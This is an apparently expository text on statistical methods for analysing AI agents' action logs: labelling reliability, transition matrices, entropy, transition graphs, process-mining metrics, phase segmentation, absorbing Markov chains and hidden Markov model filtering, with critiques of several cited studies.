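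Sequence analysis needs more reliable labels than counting does. On the 90 quotes, two people agreed on the group 86% of the time. If disagreements occurred independently, the two would agree on both labels in a consecutive pair about 74% of the time, and on all four labels in a sequence of four about 54% of the time. For sub-actions, the figures are 23% and 5%. Labelling errors affect overall counts less because some of them cancel out. When the three models labelled the same runs, they ranked the ten groups by frequency in almost the same order. Gao and colleagues conclude that their checks support comparing agents by group, and that finer interpretation needs more validation.

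Agreement also can't reveal an error that every labeller makes. A fixed rule gives the same call the same label every time, even when the label is wrong. An independent record is a stronger check where one exists. In the Eko study, a model read the agents' memory files and found that eight of the 13 had recorded climbing the Spire, the island's highest point. The simulator had logged every agent's position, and the replays confirmed all eight ascents.

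### How fine the labels should be

Coarse labels can hide the difference an analyst is looking for. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two benchmark runs of the SWE-agent harness on the same bug. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, edited the source code once and fixed the bug. GPT-4 took 36 actions and failed, and its edits produced 28 syntax errors. The label Ps shows that GPT-4 was repeatedly breaking the file. A single label for all edits would show only that it edited many times, which could be patient refinement.

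But each extra label spreads the same data over more possible sequences. With *k* labels there are *k*² possible pairs and *k*³ possible triples. A thousand runs of twelve calls contain 11,000 consecutive pairs, which would be divided as follows:

| Labels | Possible pairs | Average examples of each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 688 |
| 13 | 169 | 65 |
| 46 | 2,116 | 5 |
| 120 | 14,400 | 0.8 |

In practice, agents use only some of the possible pairs. Cho and colleagues' SWE-agent data has 24 labels and so 576 possible pairs, but they count only 51 in the model they build from it. The difficulty lies with the rare ones. If a log has *r* kinds of pair, and the rarest appears in a share *p* of runs, an analyst can expect to see every kind at least once, with probability 1 − δ, after

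*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ)

independent runs. For 51 pairs, a rarest share of 1% and a 95% chance of seeing them all, *N* is about 693. Doubling the number of pairs raises this only to about 762, but making the rarest pair ten times rarer raises it to about 6,900. Splitting a label is therefore most costly when it creates rare categories. Seeing a pair once is also far from enough to estimate how often it occurs.

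Cho and colleagues found a similar problem with models that divide the data too finely. One established method, RPNI, produced models with hundreds to tens of thousands of states, each with few examples. Its average error in predicting the next action on five datasets was 3.40 bits, compared with 2.44 bits for predictions that ignored the preceding actions. A model with one state per label, plus a starting state, had an error of 0.93 bits.

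They also tested how much the choice of labels matters for predicting failure. They compared four levels of detail, from labels that record only who produced a message (such as the user or the agent) to labels that name the tool. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. On SWE-agent runs, two labels gave an AUROC of 0.663 and 18 labels gave 0.659. On SWE-smith, another set of coding runs, four labels gave 0.688 and nine gave 0.692.

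Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is stable across meaningful levels of detail, but their evidence is limited because the three finer levels turned out to be identical on both datasets. The test therefore mainly compares very coarse labels with the default, and does not show whether finer distinctions, such as separating failed edits from clean ones, would help.

The default matched or beat the coarsest labels on ten of the twelve datasets. Their AUROCs differed by 0.05 or more on only four, where the default scored 0.05 to 0.20 higher. The coarsest scheme had three labels or fewer on all four, but having so few labels does not always lower AUROC, since two did as well as 18 on SWE-agent. Three of the four datasets come from tests of customer-service agents, where knowing which tool the agent called evidently matters. The fourth, GUI-Odyssey, is less informative because each run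 ends with the label COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, so a model can predict the outcome from that label without learning anything about the behaviour that led to it.

An analyst who is unsure how much detail to keep can start with fine labels and merge them later, because splitting a coarse label means going back to the log. The 13 labels already fall into larger groups, as do Act-ONOMY's sub-actions. Cho and colleagues also used an algorithm to merge labels in a way that discards detail but preserves information about whether the run succeeded. This raised the average AUROC across eight datasets from 0.679 to 0.722, but did not improve it on SWE-agent. The method needs runs with known outcomes, and the groups it produces are suited to predicting success. An analyst with a different question, such as whether an agent has started using a new tool, might need the distinctions it removes.

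## How regular action sequences are

A sequence of actions is regular to the extent that earlier actions help to predict the next one. A sequence can be predictable without being regular if some actions are much more common than others. If an agent reads files nine times out of ten, an analyst can usually guess its next action, but knowing its previous action may not improve the guess. If an agent always alternates between reading and editing, the two actions are equally common, but the previous action determines the next. Regularity is therefore the amount by which knowing the earlier actions reduces the analyst's uncertainty about the next one.

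### Counts and the transition matrix

The simplest way to look for regularity is to count n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive labels. The invented log, coded as S R R E T E T R E T E T (search, read, edit, test), contains eleven 2-grams. ET occurs four times, RE and TE twice each, and SR, RR and TR once each. In the 1990s, computer security researchers used short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, to detect programs behaving abnormally.

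If *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of times that action *b* directly follows action *a*, the estimated probability of *b* after *a* is

*p*(*b* | *a*) = *C*(*a*, *b*) / Σₓ *C*(*a*, *x*)

where the sum runs over every label *x*. A table of these probabilities is called a transition matrix. For the invented run it is:

| Previous action | Next: S | Next: R | Next: E | Next: T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
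| R | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The agent always ran a test after an edit. After a test, it edited again two times out of three and otherwise read a file.

### Entropy

Entropy expresses uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a certain outcome has zero bits. Without context, the entropy of the next action is

*H*₀ = −Σ *p*(*b*) log₂ *p*(*b*)

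where *p*(*b*) is the share of next actions that have label *b*. Eleven of the twelve actions in the invented run follow another action: three reads, four edits and four tests. Their entropy is 1.57 bits.

Given the previous action, the entropy is the average uncertainty within each row of the matrix, weighted by how often that row applies:

*H*₁ = −Σ *p*(*a*) Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) log₂ *p*(*b* | *a*)

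The rows for search and edit have zero entropy because only one action follows each of them. The rows for read and test have 0.92 bits each, and each applies three times out of eleven. *H*₁ is therefore (3/11 + 3/11) × 0.92, or about 0.50 bits. Knowing the previous action removes 1.07 bits, or 68% of the uncertainty.

The measured drop in entropy depends heavily on the baseline. *AutoTool* (2025) reports an entropy of 3.62 bits for the next tool, given the current one, on ToolBench, a benchmark with a large collection of software services. This is 66% below 10.64 bits, the entropy if agents chose uniformly among 1,595 tools. But entropy would also be well below 10.64 bits if agents used a few tools heavily and the rest hardly ever, in no particular order. The fair comparison is with *H*₀, which uses the tools' actual frequencies. In the invented run, a uniform baseline over the four labels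 would be 2 bits, raising the apparent gain from 1.07 bits to 1.50.

### Why twelve actions are too few

If the analyst uses the previous two actions of the invented run to predict the next, the entropy falls to 0.28 bits. With three it falls to zero, but only nine actions in the run have three predecessors, and those predecessors form seven different triples. Five of the triples occur only once, so the action that follows each one looks certain. The other two each occur twice, and each happened to be followed by the same action both times.

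Small samples therefore understate entropy, and the error grows as the context includes more previous actions. The error is smaller with only one previous action, but it still occurs. A test followed all four edits, but an agent that skips the test one time in five would still produce that result about 41% of the time.

One safeguard is to shuffle the labels, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order. One shuffle of the same twelve labels is E T R E S T T R E R T E. Its entropy falls from 1.87 bits without context to 1.23 bits given the previous action. This random order produces an apparent gain of 0.64 bits, so a good part of the original 1.07 bits could be due to chance in such a short log. In practice, an analyst would shuffle the labels thousands of times and check how often the gain is at least as large as the real one.

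Another safeguard is to estimate the probabilities from some runs and test them on others. The average surprise on the held-out runs, in bits, is

CE = −(1/*T*) Σ log₂ *p*(*a*ₜ | *a*ₜ₋₁)

where *T* is the number of predictions. This is the cross-entropy. A coincidence that the analyst mistook for a habit now makes the predictions worse. But a pair missing from the first set of runs would have a probability of zero, and so an infinite surprise. Cho and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to every count. In the invented run, the probability of a test after an edit becomes (4 + 1)/(4 + 4), or 0.625, and that of a read after an edit becomes 1/8. If the agent did read a file after an edit in a new run, the surprise would be 3 bits.

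### How far back the dependence reaches

Cho and colleagues estimated entropy with different amounts of context for three of their datasets. Two of these, SWE-agent and SWE-smith, contain coding benchmark runs, and the third, Mind2Web, contains recorded demonstrations of tasks on websites. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for a variant of the invented run.

| Entropy in bits, by number of previous labels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
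|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Invented run, with results labelled | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For SWE-agent, the previous label removes 51% of the uncertainty, the one before it removes a little more, and the third adds almost nothing. Cho and colleagues conclude that the action just before mostly determines what an agent does next. On held-out SWE-agent runs, predictions from the previous label had a cross-entropy of 1.07 bits, very close to the estimated 1.06, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain that figure. (The corresponding figures without context, 2.85 and 2.16, agree less well.)

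However, tool results also have their own label, which makes up 49.9% of the SWE-agent data. The sequence is therefore close to a strict alternation between actions and results. In a strict alternation, knowing the previous label shows whether the next is an action or a result, which is worth exactly 1 bit. So nearly all of the 1.10-bit drop from 2.16 to 1.06 could come from this alternation, which the harness imposes.

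The invented run shows the same effect. Suppose each of its twelve calls is followed by a result labelled O: S O R O R O E O, and so on. The first drop in entropy is now 1.00 bit, or 57%, even though the label before each action is always O and so never reveals which action the agent took last. That action appears only when the second label back is included. The third label back is another O, so the figures level off. They rise by 0.01 bits because the calculation with three previous labels has to leave out the start of the run. A similar effect may explain the rise for Mind2Web, since extra context can't make the next action harder to predict if the analyst measures the same actions each time.

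If SWE-agent's actions and results alternate strictly, half of the labels are almost entirely predictable, and nearly all the entropy comes from the agent's choices. The uncertainty per choice is then double the figures given, or about 2.1 bits without knowing the agent's last action and 1.6 bits with it. On this reading, knowing the last action removes about a quarter of the uncertainty about the next one, which is a real regularity but a much weaker one than a reader would infer from the 51% figure.

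An agent's earlier actions may still matter despite the levelling-off, because three previous labels include at most two of its actions, and only one when it is about to act. Cho and colleagues also trained a small neural network that could use up to 50 previous labels. On held-out SWE-agent runs, it predicted the next label correctly 85.0% of the time, compared with 65.7% for predictions from the previous label alone and 49.1% for always predicting the most common label. The longer history evidently contains a lot of information that one previous label does not, though some of it may be about how far the run has progressed rather than about any particular earlier action.

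### Patterns of four actions

Longer n-grams can show routines that pairs miss. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examined 120 benchmark runs, 40 from each of three code-repair systems, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. It sorted the actions into eight categories, such as explore, generate a fix and run tests, and set aside the 8.3% that fitted none. It then counted sequences of four actions.

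In successful runs, RepairAgent often alternated between generating a fix and either exploring or explaining, while in failed runs it often generated several fixes in a row. OpenHands mixed gathering context, writing patches and testing in its successful runs. In its failed runs, it more often repeated searches or the same cycle of testing and fixing.

Some of these patterns come from the harness. RepairAgent's harness requires a test after every fix, while the main AutoCodeRover workflow has no testing stage. An analyst who knew only the counts might conclude that one model is more careful than the other.

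Bouzenia and Pradel tried different sequence lengths and found that four to six worked best. They chose four because it gave the richest set of recurring patterns. This is reasonable for exploring data, but it makes the patterns weaker as evidence, because the same data can't be used both to pick the length that looks most patterned and to show how patterned agents are.

The sample is also small for the number of possible patterns. Eight categories can form 4,096 sequences of four, but the study's 2,822 steps can contain at most 2,462 overlapping sequences of that length. AutoCodeRover's 40 runs average six steps each, so they contain only about 120 of these sequences, perhaps 30 of them from successful runs. Some patterns will therefore be more common in failures by chance, and the study compares frequencies without a significance test.

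Long runs also distort the counts. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22, so a typical failure contributes about twice as many sequences. If the agent generates ten fixes in a row, that counts as seven occurrences of "four fixes in a row". Counting the runs that contain a pattern, instead of its occurrences, would limit this distortion. An analyst could also use half the runs to choose the sequence length and the interesting patterns, then check them on the other half.

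### Drawing the transition graph

A transition graph shows which labels can follow which. Cho and colleagues build theirs in three steps. This section illustrates them with the invented run and another short run, S R E T, from an easier bug.

1. **Build a prefix tree.** Every run starts at the same root and follows existing branches for as long as its labels match. Both runs share S and R. The first then continues to another R and the second to E, so the tree splits. It has 14 nodes besides the root.
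2. **Merge nodes by last action.** All the nodes that the runs reach by an edit become one state, E, and likewise for the other labels. This leaves four states and the start. Because E now leads to T and T leads back to E, the tree has turned into a graph with loops. The transitions carry counts: start→S 2, S→R 2, R→R 1, R→E 3, E→T 5, T→E 2 and T→R 1.
3. **Drop rare transitions.** The method removes any transition seen exactly once, unless it is the only way out of its state. R→R and T→R go, and start→S, S→R, R→E, E→T and T→E remain.

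The prefix tree alone would be little use on new data, because it accepts only runs that begin exactly like an earlier one. Coding agents seldom repeat themselves that closely, and the 2,000 SWE-agent runs follow 1,730 different sequences. The merged graph accepts any run made of pairs it has already seen, even if no agent has yet combined them that way. Dropping rare transitions removes one-off detours from a large log, but with only two runs, it has removed behaviour that may well have been normal.

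The finished graph always has one state per label plus a start state, and its transitions are the pairs from the log that remain after the last step. With the counts attached, it holds the same information as a transition matrix. In a hidden Markov model, a state need not correspond to any one label.

### Fit to new runs

Replay fitness measures how much of a run the graph can reproduce. The analyst follows the run through the graph label by label and counts the labels for which a transition exists. If *k* of a run's *T* labels have a transition, its fitness is *k*/*T*, and the fitness of a collection is the average over its runs. In the example, the longer run contains two transitions that the last step removed from the graph. If the replay skips those labels and continues, 10 of the 12 labels match, and the run's fitness is 0.83. The shorter run's fitness is 1, so the average is 0.92.

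Cho and colleagues built each graph from 80% of the runs in a dataset and replayed the other 20%.

| Dataset | Kind of task | Runs | Labels | Fitness on new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 24 | 0.999 |
| SWE-smith | Coding | 500 | 9 | 1.000 |
| WebArena | Websites | 8,337 | 24 | 1.000 |
| Mind2Web | Websites | 500 | 7 | 1.000 |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 5,000 | 24 | 1.000 |
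| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 2,166 | 26 | 0.997 |
| GUI-Odyssey | Phone apps | 7,735 | 6 | 1.000 |
| tau2-bench, airline | Customer service | 800 | 17 | 1.000 |
| tau2-bench, retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 18 | 1.000 |
| tau2-bench, telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 1.000 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 14 | 1.000 |
| Who_and_When | Several agents together | 184 | 8 | 1.000 |

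These fitness scores are less impressive than they look. With one state per label, a run loses fitness only when it contains a pair of consecutive labels that was absent from the first 80% of the runs or that the last step dropped. Most of the pairs an agent produces appear early. On SWE-agent, fitness reached 0.99 after 240 runs, although rare commands kept appearing until about run 1,200. An unfamiliar pair also lowers the score only slightly. A run of 87 labels, the average length for SWE-agent, still scores about 0.99 with one such pair.

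High fitness also doesn't show what else the graph would accept. EDSM, one of the methods Cho and colleagues tried for comparison, merged everything into a single state on the datasets where they ran it. That model accepts any sequence of known labels, so its fitness is a perfect 1.000 even though it contains no information about order.

The number of states stayed the same across five random splits of the data, but the construction guarantees this as long as every label appears in the part used to build the graph.

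### What rejecting shuffled runs adds

A model that accepts every run is useless, so Cho and colleagues also measured precision, which they define as the share of invalid runs that the graph rejects. They made invalid runs by drawing labels at random or by shuffling real runs. The graphs rejected all of the random runs and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones on the datasets tested. EDSM's single-state model would have rejected none, so the graphs contain information about order.

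Passing the shuffle test shows little about what kind of order the runs have, because a graph could pass almost perfectly by encoding only that actions and results take turns. A single forbidden pair is enough to reject a run, and the SWE-agent graph forbids one tool result directly after another. In a short run of ten actions and ten results, only 11 of the 184,756 ways to arrange the two types keep all the results apart, so this rule alone would reject more than 99.99% of shuffles. The proportion is even higher for longer runs.

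Labelling results makes the graph of the invented run much less restrictive. The run's twelve calls can come in 138,600 orders. Without result labels, the graph before any transitions are dropped accepts only 15 of them, because each edit must be followed by a test. With the result label O after every call, the graph accepts 11,550, which is every order that starts with the search. Every call now leads to the same state, from which the graph allows any action that has ever followed a result. The graph for SWE-agent has much the same shape, with the result label as a hub and transitions from it to as many as 15 other labels.

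Smaller changes are a harder test. When Cho and colleagues replaced a single label in a run with another valid one, the graphs rejected 87% of the altered SWE-agent runs and 77% of the telecom ones. Even some of these replacements must have broken the turn-taking. A stricter test would keep the results in place and shuffle only the agent's actions. Labelling each result with the action that produced it would also help, because the graph could then represent a test's result and a search's result separately.

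The graphs are still useful because they are quick to build and easy to read, and Cho and colleagues use features of each state to predict failure. But a graph can have near-perfect fitness and near-perfect rejection even if the agent chooses its next action quite freely.

### Process mining and over-permissive models

Process mining researchers drew transition graphs long before there were AI agents, and they call them directly-follows graphs. They study how organisations handle orders, insurance claims and similar work, using the records kept by the organisations' software. *LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025) also defines a looser relation, "eventually follows", which links two activities whenever one comes later in the same run. In a log with labelled results, a test eventually follows an edit but never directly follows one.

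Fitness in process mining is similar to replay fitness. *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* (2026) describes it as the proportion of recorded behaviour that a model allows. Precision in process mining measures how much of what the model allows occurs in the log, which differs from Cho and colleagues' use of the term. Every allowed option that never occurs lowers the model's precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of fitness and precision, so it is high only when both are high.

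Cho and colleagues ran three standard process-mining algorithms on ten of their datasets:

| Algorithm | Fitness | Precision | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Miner | 0.05 to 0.63 | 0.00 to 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Heuristics Miner | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Inductive Miner | 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.46 | 0.25 |

Alpha Miner handles noise poorly and can't reproduce most runs. The Inductive Miner reproduces nearly all of them, but only by allowing many sequences that agents never produce. On SWE-agent its precision is 0.13, so its F1 is only 0.23 despite perfect fitness. Process miners call the extreme case, where any activity can follow any other, a flower model because the diagram looks like petals around a centre.

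These precision scores and the 99.9% rejection rate measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the simple graph is far stricter. A model can reject nearly every shuffled run and still allow many options that agents don't use. The SWE-agent graph itself looks rather like a flower model, with tool results as its hub.

Even a loose model can be useful to a developer who knows what the agent was supposed to do. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran a toy calculator 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. One agent was meant to break the sum into steps, another to calculate using arithmetic tools, and a manager to delegate without calling tools. The graph showed occasional calls to a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the sum has none. The logs showed that the language model had sometimes added parentheses. In most runs, the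 manager also called the arithmetic tools directly.

Fournier and colleagues separate branches that the developer intended from those that arise by accident, and they ask how many runs it takes to measure a branch. To estimate a branch's share *p* to within a margin *E*, an analyst needs about

*n* = *Z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

runs that reach it, where *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A branch that agents take half the time needs 385 runs for a margin of 5 percentage points. Noticing that a branch exists takes fewer. Their 290 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one example of any branch with a true share of about 1% or more. These are figures for one fixed input, and runs on varied tasks would probably branch more.

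### Learning the labels and the states

A graph with one state per label can't represent an agent that behaves differently after its first failed test than after its fifth. Alergia, an algorithm from the 1990s, can give the same label several states. It also starts from a prefix tree, but it merges two nodes only if what follows them looks statistically alike. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, Alergia had about the same fitness as their own method but used up to six times as many states. The extra states are meant to keep track of relevant history, so their benefit would show up in better predictions rather than in fitness.

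*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) combines Alergia with labels written by a language model. The paper studies an agent that looks for security weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable test computers. The agent was run 20 times on each of 12 machines, with a limit of 20 turns. A language model first reads the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and observations. It merges categories that mean the same thing, then gives every step an action label and an observation label. Alergia turns the labelled runs into a graph with a probability on each transition.

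ATLAS includes the kind of observation in each label, so it avoids the hub that a separate result label creates. A step that found something useful and a step that produced an error get different labels, even if the agent ran the same command. As with any finer set of labels, there is less data for each one.

In the two examples that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues simplify for human readers, the learned graphs have 57 and 41 states. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns contain no more than 400 steps, so the larger graph has at most about seven steps per state on average. In another example, once the agent had discovered everything it needed to finish the task, it finished immediately in 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. Even if all 20 runs passed through that state once, the formula above gives a margin of about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take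 323 runs. The graph is therefore good evidence that the agent sometimes keeps exploring when it could finish, but it can't reliably show how often this happens.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues judge the graphs by how useful they are, for example in guiding weaker models through the same tests. A small model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts unaided and in 23 of 60 when software tracked its position in the graph and suggested one step at a time. With just a summary of the most common successful route, it succeeded in 7. This suggests that tracking the agent's position in the graph helps. But the method also stores the commands the original agent used most often for each kind of action, so some of the improvement may come from passing on those commands rather than from the graph's structure.

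The graph also depends on how the language model divides the steps. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar method to conversations. A language model reads all the sessions, writes one shared list of activities such as "request confirmation", and uses it to label every turn. Different wordings of the same request then count as one activity. But if the model puts two activities with different purposes under one label, the graph will show a regularity that the agent doesn't have. An analyst can check whether the main loops and branches still appear when a second model labels the runs.

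## Recurring states, visible and hidden

In the invented run S R R E T E T R E T E T, the agent reads two files in a row and later alternates between editing and testing. The double read is a repeated action, the same category two or more times in a row. The alternation is a loop, a sequence in which the agent returns to a category it has left. An analyst can find both by comparing labels.

A phase is a stretch of a run in which the agent works towards one goal, such as finding the fault, and it can contain many kinds of action. Calls 1 to 3 look like a search for the fault, and calls 4 to 12 look like a repair. But an analyst could also put a boundary at call 8, where the agent opens a new file after two failed attempts, and can't tell from the labels alone which division is better.

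A hidden state is an unrecorded condition, such as exploring or fixing, that a statistical model infers from the actions. It may coincide with what a reader would call a phase, but the model gives each state a probability at every step, and analysts can use those probabilities to make testable predictions.

### Where one phase ends

The simplest way to find phases is to cut every run into equal parts. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) did this with benchmark runs in which coding agents wrote programs to solve visual puzzles. Claude Code mostly viewed and measured the image in the early part, wrote the program in the middle, and checked its output in the last part, where 56% of its calls were to view an image. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had no clear boundary between looking and coding, and kept probing the image as it revised its program. The median number of calls before the first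 write to the solution file was 3 for Codex, 7 for Claude Code and 19 for Gemini CLI. Equal parts make runs of different lengths comparable, but the cuts fall at the same fractions of every run, regardless of what the agent is doing.

A language model can look for natural boundaries instead. In *FileGram* (2026), a model reads a compact timeline of file operations and marks where the focus shifts. The software keeps at most four boundaries and merges any segment with fewer than three events into the one before, so no run can have more than five phases. *CodeTracer* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failed coding runs, typically divides a run into 3 to 15 stages. Comparing the two systems' phase counts would reveal more about their settings than about the agents.

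The agent can also mark the boundaries itself. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) defines a phase as the stretch of a run in which the agent works from one explanation of the fault, and has the agent declare each new explanation as it adopts one. In the invented run, the agent might have declared at call 4 that the total needed rounding and at call 8 that the discount was applied at the wrong point. These declarations would mark a boundary that an analyst could only guess at from the tool names. But logs of ordinary use rarely contain them, and a declaration, like other written reasoning, may not give the actual reason the agent acted.

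### Loops in one deployed agent

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, looked for recurring patterns in real use. The data are 347 tasks that one agent, DunCrew, carried out over eight days in March and April 2026. They included software development, web searches, data analysis and writing documents. Deng sorted the steps into four categories: explore, execute (such as writing a file or running a command), plan, and verify (such as running a test or rereading a file the agent has just written). The transition matrix was:

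| Previous step | Next: execute | Next: plan | Next: verify | Next: explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 68.0% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 20.1% |
| Plan | 20.7% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 56.8% |
| Verify | 19.5% | 40.2% | 1.1% | 39.1% |
| Explore | 23.0% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 57.2% |

After an execution step, the next step was also execution 68% of the time. If this probability doesn't depend on how long a streak has already lasted, the average streak is 1 / (1 − 0.68), or about three steps.

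Verification followed execution only 2.1% of the time, which Deng calls the agent's most significant structural weakness. The figure is a poor measure of how much work went unchecked because it excludes checks that come after an execution and then a plan, and the agent verified far more often after planning. If what follows a plan doesn't depend on what came before it, including those checks adds 0.098 × 0.225, or about 2.2 percentage points, roughly doubling the rate. DunCrew also has a separate component, the Critic, that checks work implicitly, and some actions, such as web searches, leave nothing to run a test on.

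The matrix doesn't show the agent's unprompted habits either. Deng's software monitored the sequence in 246 of the 347 tasks and could add a corrective message to the agent's instructions. It did so at least once in 193 of those tasks. Its rules included instructions to verify work after three executions without a check and to stop exploring after 12 explorations in a row.

Deng also labelled 2,000 benchmark runs by SWE-agent and reports the same verification deficit there. But verification followed 54.2% of edits in successful runs and 28.1% in failed ones, both far above 2.1%. At most, these runs show the same association between checking and success. Even this is uncertain, because Deng counted submitting the finished work as verification, so an agent that edited a file and submitted it untested would appear to have checked it. The paper also gives a second, lower pair of figures for the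 same comparison, 28.1% and 13.5%.

Deng considers the plan, explore, plan loop the most dangerous. The agent makes a plan, gathers information and then plans again without having acted. This loop occurred in 42 tasks, of which 83.3% succeeded. Deng reports this as 10.4% below the overall success rate of 92.5%, but 10.4 points is the gap from the 93.8% success rate of tasks without the loop.

The evidence that this loop is harmful rests on seven failures. A simple comparison of the two success rates gives a p-value of about 0.02, but four categories allow 64 three-step patterns, and a result this strong could easily occur by chance among so many. An agent may also return to planning because the task is difficult, so the loop could be a symptom of difficulty rather than a cause of failure. Repetition alone was not a warning sign, as tasks with three explorations in a row succeeded 94.4% of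 the time.

### Chains with an end

Deng's matrix describes how the agent moves between kinds of work but not how the work ends. An analyst can add two end states, success and failure, which a run never leaves. These are absorbing states, and a chain that always reaches one is an absorbing Markov chain.

Suppose an agent alternates between editing and testing. After each test, it succeeds with probability 0.3, gives up with probability 0.1, and edits again with probability 0.6. Let *x* be the expected number of steps left when it is about to edit, and *y* the number left when it is about to test. An edit takes one step and always leads to a test. A test takes one step and leads back to an edit 60% of the time. So

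*x* = 1 + *y*

*y* = 1 + 0.6*x*

and *x* = 5. The probability of eventual success, *s*, follows in the same way. The agent either succeeds at the next test or returns to editing with the same chances as before, so *s* = 0.3 + 0.6*s*, which gives 0.75.

With more states, a matrix does the same work. If *Q* holds the transition probabilities among the working states and *I* is the identity matrix, then

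*N* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹

gives the expected number of visits to each working state before the run ends. In the example, an agent that starts with an edit makes 2.5 edits and 2.5 tests on average, and these add up to the five steps. Multiplying *N* by each state's probability of moving directly to success gives the chance of eventual success.

The chain can also be used to calculate how much a limit on steps would lower the agent's success rate. The agent succeeds at its first test with probability 0.3, at its second with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and at its third with probability 0.108. A limit of six steps would therefore reduce its success rate from 75% to about 59%.

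*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a procedure for building such chains from agents' logs. The procedure groups similar steps into states, counts the transitions and endings, and adds 1 to each count to avoid zero probabilities. If a run stops before its outcome is known, the procedure counts its transitions but no ending. This matters for logs of real use, where many sessions have no recorded outcome.

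The paper tested the procedure on seven artificial collections of 400 runs each. It built a chain from half of each collection and used it to predict what share of the other half would have succeeded by each step. The predictions were never more than 5.3 percentage points off. But an absorbing chain had generated all the runs, so the test shows that the procedure can recover a chain when there is one. The paper says this doesn't prove that real agents' runs follow one.

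Correct predictions of when runs succeed are also weak evidence for the chain. Another of the paper's simulations produced 15 collections in which the next state depended on the previous two, which a simple chain can't represent. A check on the timing of successes didn't reject the chain for any of them, but a direct comparison with a model that uses the previous two states rejected it for all 15.

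A real agent's next step probably depends on more than its latest one. In the example, the agent has a 30% chance of passing its tenth test, the same as on its first, whereas a real agent that has failed nine times has probably misdiagnosed the bug or met a hard one. Differences between tasks cause a related error. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, a single chain would put its success rate at 50%. The chain would then predict that two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time, when the true figure is 41%. The paper suggests using such gaps to detect conditions that the chain leaves out, and names hidden Markov models as a natural next step when the chain doesn't fit.

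### A hidden Markov model step by step

A hidden Markov model (HMM) assumes that an unrecorded state changes from step to step, and that each state produces actions with its own probabilities. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines an HMM by the probabilities of starting in each state, of moving from each state to another, and of seeing each action in each state. The next state and the current action each depend only on the current state. The model also assumes that these probabilities stay fixed, so models for behaviour that shifts over weeks have to relax that assumption.

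Suppose a coding agent is always either exploring or fixing. It is equally likely to start in either state, and from one step to the next it stays in the same state with probability 0.8. Its actions have these probabilities:

| State | Look | Edit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fixing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No action occurs in only one of the two states, so a single action is never enough to identify the state with certainty. The agent sometimes edits while exploring, perhaps to add a line that prints a value, and sometimes looks at a file while fixing.

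The agent's first action is a look. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is fixing is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20

Before the next action, the state may have changed. The agent was fixing and has continued, or it was exploring and has switched, so the probability of fixing is now 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.32. The next action is an edit, which is four times as likely in the fixing state, and the same rule gives

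0.32 × 0.4 / (0.32 × 0.4 + 0.68 × 0.1) = 0.65

The analyst repeats these two calculations for every action:

| Action | Probability of fixing before the action | Probability of fixing after it |
|---|---|---|
| Look | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Edit | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Test | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Look | 0.71 | 0.38 |

The last look lowers the probability of fixing from 0.85 to 0.38, but a look at the start of the run gave 0.20. The edit and the test still count in favour of fixing, so a look in the middle of a repair is weaker evidence of exploring than one at the start. A transition matrix that uses only the previous action would treat the two looks the same. Cho and colleagues found that a neural network with a long history predicted benchmark runs much better than the previous label alone. A hidden state is one compact way to carry some of that history forward.

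This calculation, called filtering, uses only the actions so far, so it can run while the agent is working. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes monitors that raise an alarm when the probability of a dangerous state passes a threshold. Its example is a vehicle that may have left an icy road. The paper assumes a known, correct HMM, and obtaining one is the hard part for an AI agent.

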